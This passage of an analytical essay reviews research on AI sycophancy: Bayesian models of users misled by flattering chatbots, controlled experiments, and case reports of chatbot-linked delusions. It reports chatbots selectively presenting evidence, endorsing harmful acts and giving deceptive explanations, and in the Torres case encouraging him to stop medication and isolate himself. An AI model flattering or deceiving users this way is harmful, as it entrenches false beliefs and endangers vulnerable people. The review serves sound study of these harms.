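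In the model, each fact has a 40 per cent chance of favouring the false answer, so an impartial chatbot gives the user misleading evidence at that rate. A chatbot with two facts to choose from has at least one that favours the false answer 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a factual sycophant can usually support a user's false opinion without lying. With ten facts, it could do so more than 99 per cent of the time, and the ban on inventing facts would make almost no difference.

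A standard formula for random walks gives the share of naive users who would ever reach 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood under these settings. The percentages below are for a conversation with no time limit, so the rates within 100 rounds are somewhat lower.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic (π) | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
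| 10% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

Restricting the assistant to true facts helps a lot in this case. It helps less as the number of available facts grows, and on a subject such as vaccines or a troubled marriage, an assistant has far more than two to choose from.

### Warning the user

The other remedy is to tell the user that chatbots can be sycophantic. A warned user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about the vaccine and the chatbot together.

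On average, users learn roughly how sycophantic their chatbot is. If it is very sycophantic, they discount what it tells them and stay undecided, and if it is mostly honest, they come to believe the truth. They become sure of the falsehood far less often than naive users do, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate falls again from 0.6 upwards, where the flattery is frequent enough for users to detect.

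Chandra and colleagues correctly conclude that even a user who knows the chatbot's strategy is vulnerable, but the risk to her is small. If her beliefs about the chatbot are accurate, a run of replies that favours the falsehood by 99 to 1 is 99 times less probable when the vaccine is safe than when it is dangerous. Such replies can therefore mislead at most about 1 per cent of users like her, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. This limit does not apply to the naive user, whose risk is as high as 50 per cent at high values of π. Most of the danger in the model comes from the naive user's mistaken beliefs about the chatbot. As Chandra and colleagues point out, a risk of 1 per cent or less would still matter for products with more than a billion users.

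When the researchers combined the remedies, fewer users were misled than when users were naive, but a factual sycophant misled warned users more often than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a pattern of selected truths is harder to detect than one of inventions. This gives a warned user reason to be cautious even of an assistant that cites genuine sources, because the citations rule out invention but also remove the clearest sign that the assistant is choosing its evidence to please her.

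### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the warned user to the judge in *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economics paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011). A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full result of his investigation, but he chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question.

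If 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty. She also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but this doesn't help her, because convicting is still a reasonable response to the evidence she has.

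The judge's beliefs are always justified. Her confidence in a defendant's guilt is 50 per cent after an incriminating result and zero after any other, which averages out to the 30 per cent she started with. The prosecutor cannot change that average, but he can make it more likely that her confidence reaches the level at which she acts. A sycophantic chatbot has a similar effect on a user who has been warned. The user's beliefs are also right on average, but they reach 99 per cent confidence in a false claim more often than they would with an impartial source.

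The comparison is looser in other ways. The prosecutor plans how to get a particular verdict, while the chatbot supports whatever the user has just said. The prosecutor must also disclose everything he finds, whereas the factual sycophant may withhold a fact. This puts the chatbot in a stronger position, since it can look at the evidence before deciding what to show.

### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

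Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar result by treating sycophancy as a sampling problem. Their user is trying to discover a pattern. She forms a hypothesis, tells the chatbot about it and receives an example. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and draw examples from the real process, and with enough of them the user would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws examples that the user's hypothesis would produce. She updates on them as if they were independent evidence, although the chatbot generated them by assuming she was right.

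Batista and Griffiths prove that an example of this kind leaves the probability of each hypothesis unchanged when averaged over many such users. If a fifth of users had the right idea before the conversation, about a fifth will have it afterwards, but each user will be more confident in what she believed at the start. The proof assumes only that the user is wrong about where the examples came from, not that she engages in wishful thinking.

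A small calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the user is trying to work out which triples of numbers obey a hidden rule. Her own rule fits 5 triples, and the true rule fits 50, including those 5. She considers only these two rules, thinks them equally likely, and assumes that each example is drawn at random from the triples that obey the true rule. A triple that fits her rule would then have a 1 in 5 chance of being drawn if her rule is right, and a 1 in 50 chance if the broader rule is right. Each such example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of her rule by 10, so three of them take her from even odds to 1,000 to 1.

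She is reasoning well. If the examples had been random draws from 50 triples, the chance that all three would fall among her 5 would have been only 1 in 1,000, and any triple outside them would have refuted her rule. But the assistant picked all three from her 5 because she had told it her rule, and it would have done the same whichever rule was true. The examples are therefore no evidence for her rule, and her odds should have stayed at 1 to 1.

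A little suspicion would have helped her a great deal. If she had allowed a 10 per cent chance that the assistant was choosing examples to suit her, the three triples would have raised her odds to only about 10 to 1, and no number of similar examples could have raised them past that. With a 1 per cent suspicion, the three triples would have raised her odds to about 91 to 1, and the ceiling would have been 100 to 1. In this example, a warning helps much more than any number of extra examples, which fits the large benefit that Chandra and colleagues found for warned users.

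### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to work out the rule. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. Most people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up, and then proposed triples that fitted their guess, so they learned little.

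In the new version, the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the triples. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, stated their hypothesis, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Each participant used a chatbot with one of five sets of instructions. One version chose triples that fitted both the participant's hypothesis and the true rule, another chose triples that fitted the rule but not the hypothesis, and a third took its triples from a fixed list of random even numbers. The default version had no instructions about how to choose triples.

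| Chatbot's triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The remaining version had instructions to praise participants warmly but none about which triples to show, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. So effusive praise did not do noticeably more harm than the default behaviour, and the choice of examples seems to be what mattered.

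People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. This is the firmest result, a difference of 23.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The random-triples group also lost most of their confidence, which was appropriate because about 70 per cent of them still had the wrong rule after three rounds. Users of the default chatbot became slightly more confident, although they were wrong far more often.

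Other comparisons are weaker. Triples that fitted the hypothesis led to fewer discoveries than triples that broke it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths report that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one told to confirm. But for discovery, they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 points as equivalent, and the default rate was only 5.9 per cent. The evidence on confidence is better, because users of both chatbots became more confident, while the groups that saw random or contrary triples became much less confident.

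More people dropped out before the final rating when the triples were random (16.1 per cent) than when they fitted the hypothesis (1.8 per cent), perhaps because the game was more frustrating. This difference can't explain the main result, because even if everyone who left the random group had failed, roughly a quarter of that group would still have found the rule.

Surprisingly, random triples worked better than triples selected to prove people wrong, and the researchers' example suggests a reason. For someone who thinks the numbers go up by two, a contrary triple might be 2, 8, 14, which breaks that rule but still goes up in equal steps. A random triple of even numbers is likely to break several wrong ideas at once.

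Batista and Griffiths suggest three possible reasons for the default chatbot's behavior. A model may have learned in training that agreement earns high ratings, it may treat a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it, or it may simply continue the conversation in the most coherent way. Only the first involves pleasing the user, but the effect on the user is the same in each case. The experiment was also short (a median of 5.4 minutes) and abstract, and unlike Wason's participants, these could not propose their own triples. It is a good test of whether selected examples mislead people, but it doesn't show how much they would mislead someone with a settled view about politics or a friend.

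### Which assumptions matter

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but that limit applies only to people in the same position. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, never finds out whether she was right, and meets only weak evidence. A real person may reason less well and still do better, because she can ask a friend or see what happens when she gets the vaccine. The naive user also believes something about chatbots that many people no longer believe.

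Several researchers have since changed these assumptions. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, kept the Bayesian user but replaced the simulated chatbot with GPT-4o, in 200 conversations of 30 turns. When they instructed GPT-4o to be highly sycophantic, every user became more than 90 per cent sure of the falsehood. This result counted ambiguous replies, about 40 per cent of the total, as agreement. Counting them as disagreement lowered the figure to 55.8 per cent. Without the instruction to be sycophantic, almost no users came to believe the falsehood. Beaumaster and Schrater conclude that the danger lies in how companies set up their products, which is probably true when a chatbot openly agrees with a strange belief. But nobody had told the default chatbot in the 2-4-6 experiment to confirm anything, so a model that would not endorse a delusion may still choose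 examples that fit its user's beliefs.

Beaumaster and Schrater also divide users into those who want to learn and those who want validation. An assistant can't tell them apart when both type the same message. They simulated software that detects when a user's confidence rises while uncertainty collapses, and then restores an earlier, more open state of belief. It cut the share of simulated users who went wrong from 53.6 to 9.0 per cent, but it did so by changing their beliefs directly, which no program can do to a person. Validation-seekers went wrong 48 times as often as learners, but this ratio depends heavily on how strongly the researchers assumed validation-seekers would resist correction. Other values gave ratios from under 2 to more than 300.

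*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) treats a user's confidence as a quantity that changes continuously. In the simplest version, confidence *H* (in log-odds, with zero meaning undecided) changes at the rate *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*. Here *a* is the strength of the feedback, defined as the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, and *r* measures the user's tendency to return to doubt. If *a* is less than 2*r*, the user always drifts back to being undecided. Above that point, being undecided becomes unstable, and a slight leaning grows into a firm conviction one way or the other. Strong outside evidence can still reverse the conviction, but a chatbot that cherry-picks true facts is harder to counter than one that gets things wrong.

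Similarly, in Chandra and colleagues' model, a naive user who gets every reply from a factual sycophant will on average move back toward the truth if they are less than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, and further away if they are surer than that. The timing of outside evidence therefore matters, because a user past that point needs more of it to recover.

A later paper, *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), gives each user friends as well as a chatbot. In its model, a few well-connected people who learn the truth can pull the whole network out of a false belief, but the model assumes that these people ignore everyone else's opinions. Ghosh and colleagues also describe an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot grows more sycophantic as the user shows satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) likewise models user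 and chatbot as amplifying each other's false beliefs. None of these models can establish how common such spirals are, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured in real users.

### Selection inside an extended mind

The users in these models are far more sophisticated than the agreement monitor described earlier. They weigh every piece of evidence correctly, given what they assume about its source, but they still go wrong when the source selects the evidence and they don't know it. So someone who makes an assistant part of her thinking, as Otto did with his notebook, cannot count on her own good judgment to correct for this selection, because she applies that judgment to what the assistant gives her.

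Suppose Otto's notes on a restaurant, kept over years, record ten good meals and ten bad ones. He tells his assistant that he thinks he likes the place, and it searches his notes and shows him three of the good meals. The entries are all true, and because he wrote them himself, they also meet the past-endorsement condition, which most of an assistant's output fails. But if he treats the three as a representative sample, he will be too confident that he likes the restaurant. He could also have read only the favorable entries in a paper notebook, but he would have selected them himself.

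The conditions for cognitive extension do not address how a resource selects the information it provides. Inga may well recall agreeable examples first too, so this kind of selection is no reason to deny that an assistant can be part of a mind. But as with the slanted political explanations, checking each statement would not help much, because Otto could verify all three meals and still learn nothing about the other seventeen.

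Otto would learn more by starting a new conversation and telling the assistant that he thinks he dislikes the restaurant. Ghosh and colleagues propose a similar test, in which the user starts several separate conversations as someone undecided, leaning slightly in a different direction each time, and checks whether the evidence changes to match. If the assistant now shows Otto three bad meals, he has learned that it was selecting evidence to fit his opinion. He would have little occasion to run such a test if he used the assistant as Clark describes, without noticing it, because he would first have to stop and wonder why he was seeing those three entries.

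## Controlled experiments on people who use agreeable or deceptive assistants

In the formal models, researchers set how much users trust the assistant, so they need experiments to measure how much an agreeable reply changes a real person's beliefs. In most experiments so far, researchers randomly assign each person to an assistant instructed to agree, disagree or stay neutral, then compare what people believe after a single conversation.

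### Advice about a quarrel

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), from the group that built the ELEPHANT benchmark. They first tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. The prompts were general requests for advice, Reddit posts by people whom other readers had blamed, and descriptions of harmful acts such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document.

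On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a ratio, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design. The models backed 51 per cent of those posters and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts. These percentages exclude replies that took no clear position on the user's actions. For general advice, a typical model took a clear position in only 885 of 3,027 replies.

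Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit and read a reply that either supported their actions or said they were in the wrong, as Reddit readers had. In the third, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after a supportive reply than after a critical one.

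| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five per cent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the assistant, compared with 50 per cent after a supportive one. The supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

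The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they knew much more about those quarrels than a short description could convey. These results are more realistic, and an average shift of one point on a seven-point scale after eight turns is still large.

Flattery may not have caused the whole shift. People in the comparison group heard that they had behaved badly, so the gap could come from the praise, the criticism or both. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because they found that people often took a neutral reply as approval.

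Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral assistant by having a second model remove any validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral assistant did.

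The two sets of results are compatible because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right. Together they raise the possibility that much of the harm comes from the user not hearing criticism. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which the sycophantic source hardly ever contradicted the user's errors.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had a control group talk to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs, which gave them a comparison without criticism. The other participants discussed a divisive political issue with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them or, in the first two experiments, one with no special instructions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the first experiment had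 1,083 people discuss gun control with GPT-4o, and the second had 1,019 discuss abortion, immigration or healthcare with GPT-5. The third had 1,183 people and added Claude and Gemini.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that talking to a validating chatbot made people's attitudes slightly more extreme (by 2.68 percentage points) and more certain (by 4.04). Talking to a challenging chatbot made their attitudes slightly less extreme (by 2.28 points) and less certain. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. People who talked to validating chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

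The third experiment separated one-sided facts from validation, which a sycophantic chatbot usually provides together. Some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, and others only agreed or disagreed. The agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one did, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Similarly, Batista and Griffiths found that the choice of examples mattered more than praise in the 2-4-6 task. Both results support the formal models' worry about a "factual" sycophant that never lies but selects its evidence.

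A smaller experiment, Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), found no such effect on opinions. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline had no added instructions. Two hundred people discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stricter moderation of social media, with up to seven turns on each. They changed their rating of the proposal in about 37 per cent of discussions, whichever version they used.

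With about 50 people per version, this experiment could easily have missed shifts as small as those Rathje and colleagues measured. It did find that confidence fell more often with the accuracy-first version (13.9 per cent of discussions) than with the baseline (3.6 per cent), though the overall result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Average confidence rose with all four versions. Like a sycophantic assistant that doesn't criticise a user's part in a quarrel, the baseline seems to have given people fewer occasions to doubt themselves.

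### A problem with a right answer

Opinions on gun control can't be marked as correct, so these experiments cannot show whether users ended up further from the truth. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task whose results they could check. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two short programs, one that predicted people's incomes and another that predicted wine quality. Each program had four planted faults, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other.

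Each student repaired two programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a corrective chatbot, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but only the sycophantic one was instructed to agree. Another model with access to the solutions identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this to whichever chatbot the student was using.

With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49 per cent of the improvement that a full repair would have brought. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely, but the difference between the chatbots was too large to attribute to chance.

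Before and after using each chatbot, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). On statements they had wrong at the start, only the corrective chatbot moved the students' ratings towards the truth. Neither the corrective nor the sycophantic chatbot significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already correct. The number of students' correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the corrective one mainly changed how strongly students held their beliefs.

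This is a clear case of an assistant correcting false beliefs, although not every student accepted the correction. One student thought that because the income program used only six features, it was not "overfitting" (learning the quirks of its training data). The corrective chatbot explained that it was. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed.

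The size of the benefit probably doesn't carry over to ordinary assistants, which have no answer sheet. The harm also depended on students saying what they thought was wrong. In trial runs, people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, and the two chatbots behaved alike. Bo and colleagues therefore had participants write down their own hypotheses first and encouraged them to start from those.

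This may help to explain why Naveed and Fain found no harm in a second experiment, on writing. They had 198 people draft two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them after feedback from one of the four versions. Another model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without information about which version had given the feedback. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between the versions. A complaint about headphones gives an assistant few false beliefs to confirm. The emails may also have been too easy for good criticism to make much difference.

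### Deceptive explanations

Unlike a sycophantic assistant, which only has to agree with its user, a deceptive one may have to lead people to something they don't yet believe. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether false explanations help it do this. Their 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. The AI explained each verdict to 300 participants, and the other 289 saw only the verdict.

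The researchers generated the explanations by having GPT-3, an older model, complete sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and then selected the best results. For example, an explanation supporting a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" described a nationwide bus tour. GPT-3 had no stake in what anyone believed, so any intention to deceive was the researchers'. Participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

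False verdicts with explanations changed people's beliefs more than false verdicts alone or honest explanations did. The comparison with honest explanations is harder to interpret, because someone who already rates a true headline as true can raise that rating only slightly when an honest explanation agrees. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing. Neither trust in AI nor a high score on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind made a reliable difference.

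*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, also covers trivia questions and has 1,192 participants in all. One sample item classes the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true. The "deceptive" explanation is that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact orange, so anyone this explanation persuaded learned something true. The 2025 paper is safer to rely on because its participant numbers cover only the headlines.

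In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed this work with a study of longer arguments. They sorted the methods used in 3,360 deceptive messages from four families of models into eight strategies, including distorting information, misusing authority and exploiting uncertainty, and tested the strategies on 602 people. The messages were much more persuasive when they opposed what the reader already thought. People who knew little about a topic shifted especially far when a message distorted information or exploited uncertainty. Unlike Danry and colleagues, they found that scores on the reflection test mattered, at least for two of the strategies.

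So a source can change people's minds without agreeing with them first. An honest assistant can correct people this way. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

### Trust, accuracy and agreement

Clark's endorsement condition would be fairly safe if people stopped checking a source only after it had proved accurate. In these experiments, trust followed agreement more closely than accuracy. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones. They placed 6 to 8 per cent more trust in the supportive assistant's competence and 6 to 9 per cent more in its integrity, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. Participants in Rathje and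 colleagues' experiments saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

Naveed and Fain compared people's trust with a direct measure of accuracy. On neutral questions, all four of their versions were right between 53 and 54 per cent of the time. On a separate set of questions, where a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. Yet people trusted the accuracy-first version less than the baseline, rating it 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26.

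These people had discussed policies with the assistant but never saw it answer the test questions, so they weren't knowingly choosing the less accurate one. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, which may have made them trust it somewhat less. More agreement did not always lead to more trust, since neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views more than 70 per cent of the time on standard tests, and people may not have noticed or valued additional agreement.

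The students repairing programs had a better chance to judge accuracy, because they could run the code and see its scores. They noticed that their programs had improved more with the corrective chatbot, but they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. When asked afterwards whether the chatbots differed, 17 of the 24 students described no difference related to sycophancy. Some blamed themselves, saying they had asked the sycophantic chatbot worse questions.

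This bears on Clark's suggestion that the brain can monitor a tool in the background by learning from errors. Students could see the errors, but a student who blames a bad result on their own question has no reason to trust the chatbot less. Knowing about sycophancy in general did not ensure that students recognised it. Twelve students said that chatbots they used in daily life contradicted themselves to keep agreeing, but eight of them did not identify this behaviour in the chatbot they had just used.

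People's stated trust in a source may also be a poor guide to how it affects them. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and told others that the same reply came from an AI. The AI label lowered trust in the source's competence by about 0.6 points and in its integrity by about 1.1, but sycophantic replies shifted people's judgments of the quarrel about as much under either label. Yeo and colleagues had ten people think aloud as they read, and found that a plausible overall story could persuade them even while they doubted particular details.

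A source can influence people without their endorsing what it says. Advertisements sway shoppers who would never call them trustworthy, and they do not count as part of a shopper's memory. To show automatic endorsement, an experiment would have to record whether people acted on a reply without checking it. Bo and colleagues came closest by logging what students did with each piece of advice. The students relied on the two chatbots about equally often but spent far more of their time acting on bad advice when using the sycophantic one, so their reliance did not adjust to the quality of the advice.

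### Three weeks of use

Most participants in these experiments used their chatbot only once and knew they were in a study, whereas Otto trusts his notebook after years of using it. The longest experiment, by Ibrahim and colleagues, began with 1,400 Americans and lasted three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group used no assistant. The suggested topics were situations in which unthinking support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. About 84 per cent of those with an assistant completed every session.

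People felt better understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one from the start, and the gap grew. They also reported that they more strongly intended to follow its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends or family. On this measure, they differed from the neutral group by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

People with the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied about 56 per cent of the time.

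The trial found no effect on most measures of belief. People with the sycophantic assistant felt no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, and no less aware that they might be wrong. They also did not rate themselves further above the average person, whereas Rathje and colleagues found that effect after much shorter conversations. The topics and comparison groups differed, so the two studies don't directly conflict. But the trial does not support the idea that flattery steadily inflates people's confidence over a few weeks.

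Sycophancy may still affect where people look for a second opinion, and a friend is one of the few sources that can contradict both the user and the assistant. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who had discussed a problem with the sycophantic assistant were more likely to feel they had talked it through enough, and expected that making a friend or relative understand would take slightly more effort.

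The three-week trial was still short compared with the use that cognitive extension presupposes, and its assistant kept no memory between sessions. Longer use could make people more trusting or more careful. In the programming experiment, sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots heavily, which might mean that experience helps. This is weak evidence, because there were only 24 students and the researchers observed their chatbot habits rather than assigning them.

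The experiments also leave out the choice of assistant that people make in ordinary life, because researchers assigned one to each participant. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled versions and pick the one they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version over the neutral and challenging ones. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. If people choose this way outside the laboratory, the assistants they keep for years and stop checking will tend to be agreeable, even if no single conversation makes anyone more trusting.

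## Case reports of delusion, and whether a harmful tool can be part of a mind

Researchers cannot ethically try to give participants delusions, so the evidence on the worst outcomes comes from courts, journalists, support groups and clinics. Two cases are unusually well documented, one from a criminal court and one from a newspaper that obtained the transcript.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On 25 December 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023 he was sentenced to nine years in custody, starting in a secure psychiatric hospital.

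*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out how the plan developed. Chail told a psychiatrist that he conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He applied for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on 2 December, and created one called Sarai.

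Over the next three weeks he told Sarai that he was an assassin and that his purpose was to kill the Queen. When he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, it said no. It encouraged the plan, reassuring him when he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. But it also wrote that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered this, and Hilliard accepted his explanation.

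Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought Chail had been psychotic, meaning that he had lost contact with reality. The third, Nigel Blackwood, disagreed, arguing that people with a very powerful psychosis don't apologise for what they are about to do (BBC News, 2023). But he thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced Chail's intentions. Hilliard concluded that Chail became psychotic no earlier than September and was psychotic by 25 December. Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill, and Hilliard found his responsibility "still significant".

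### Eugene Torres

The second case comes from The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, soon after a difficult breakup, he began using it to discuss the theory that the world is a computer simulation. Its replies grew longer and more rapturous, and described him as one of a few souls placed in a false system to wake it from within.

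Torres spent the next week believing he was trapped in a false universe. He followed ChatGPT's advice to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut himself off from friends and family. He asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he completely believed he could, and ChatGPT answered that he would not fall. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality.

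He had thought of ChatGPT as a search engine that knew more than any person could, and did not know that it tended to flatter its users. He was much like the naive user in the formal models, who mistakes an agreeable source for an impartial one. He also came close to meeting the trust-and-glue conditions, since he consulted ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day and followed its instructions.

About five days in, Torres wrote that a message telling him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. This could have given him reason to doubt everything he had come to believe, but ChatGPT explained it away as the work of a panicked "Pattern". He began to doubt ChatGPT only when he needed 20 dollars to renew his subscription and its suggestions for getting the money didn't work. He could see that failure at once, but no ordinary event could have shown him that he was not in a simulation.

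When he accused ChatGPT of lying, it agreed and told him that it had done the same to 12 other people and that he was the first to survive and demand reform. This was as flattering as the earlier replies, and he believed it too. When the article appeared, he thought he was in contact with a sentient AI whose morality he had to protect from OpenAI.

### What the reports can and cannot show

The best-known count of such cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group founded in March 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reported in January that the group had about 200 members, including friends and relatives. The Logic later reported that it had helped 357 people, and Audience Intelligence, retelling a BBC investigation, gives a figure of 414 documented cases. A Guardian article from March 2026, quoted by Irish Tech News, reported that the group's stories came from 22 countries and included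 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations.

These figures count different things, and they come only from people who found the group. Among more than a billion users, 414 cases would be fewer than one in two million. But most of those affected have probably never heard of the Human Line Project, so the true rate could be far higher. Researchers can estimate frequency better by sampling ordinary conversations. Irish Tech News also quotes a report on a study by Anthropic and the University of Toronto of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that cases of "reality distortion" were rare. But even a good sample of conversations can't establish how many people went on to believe what they had read.

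Studies that start from known cases have the opposite problem. Researchers look for people who came to harm, so these studies show what happens in conversations that went badly. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes one such analysis, in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions. The Logic reports that the Human Line Project referred 12 of the 19 cases in a Stanford study.

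Clinics have begun to publish their own case series. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61 per cent of the cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This may mean that such people are especially vulnerable, but only if first episodes make up a smaller share of all the centre's patients with psychosis. The figure also leaves the direction of causation open, since chatbots may help to bring on a first episode, or people who are becoming ill but are not yet diagnosed may turn to a chatbot to make sense of what is happening to them.

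Some psychiatrists want a name that leaves this question open. *We Build Around It*, by valethrum, reports that Morrin and colleagues rejected "AI psychosis" in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026 and proposed "AI-associated delusions", which means only that the belief and the heavy use of AI occurred together. They also noted that these patients seldom have the hallucinations and disordered thought that usually accompany psychosis.

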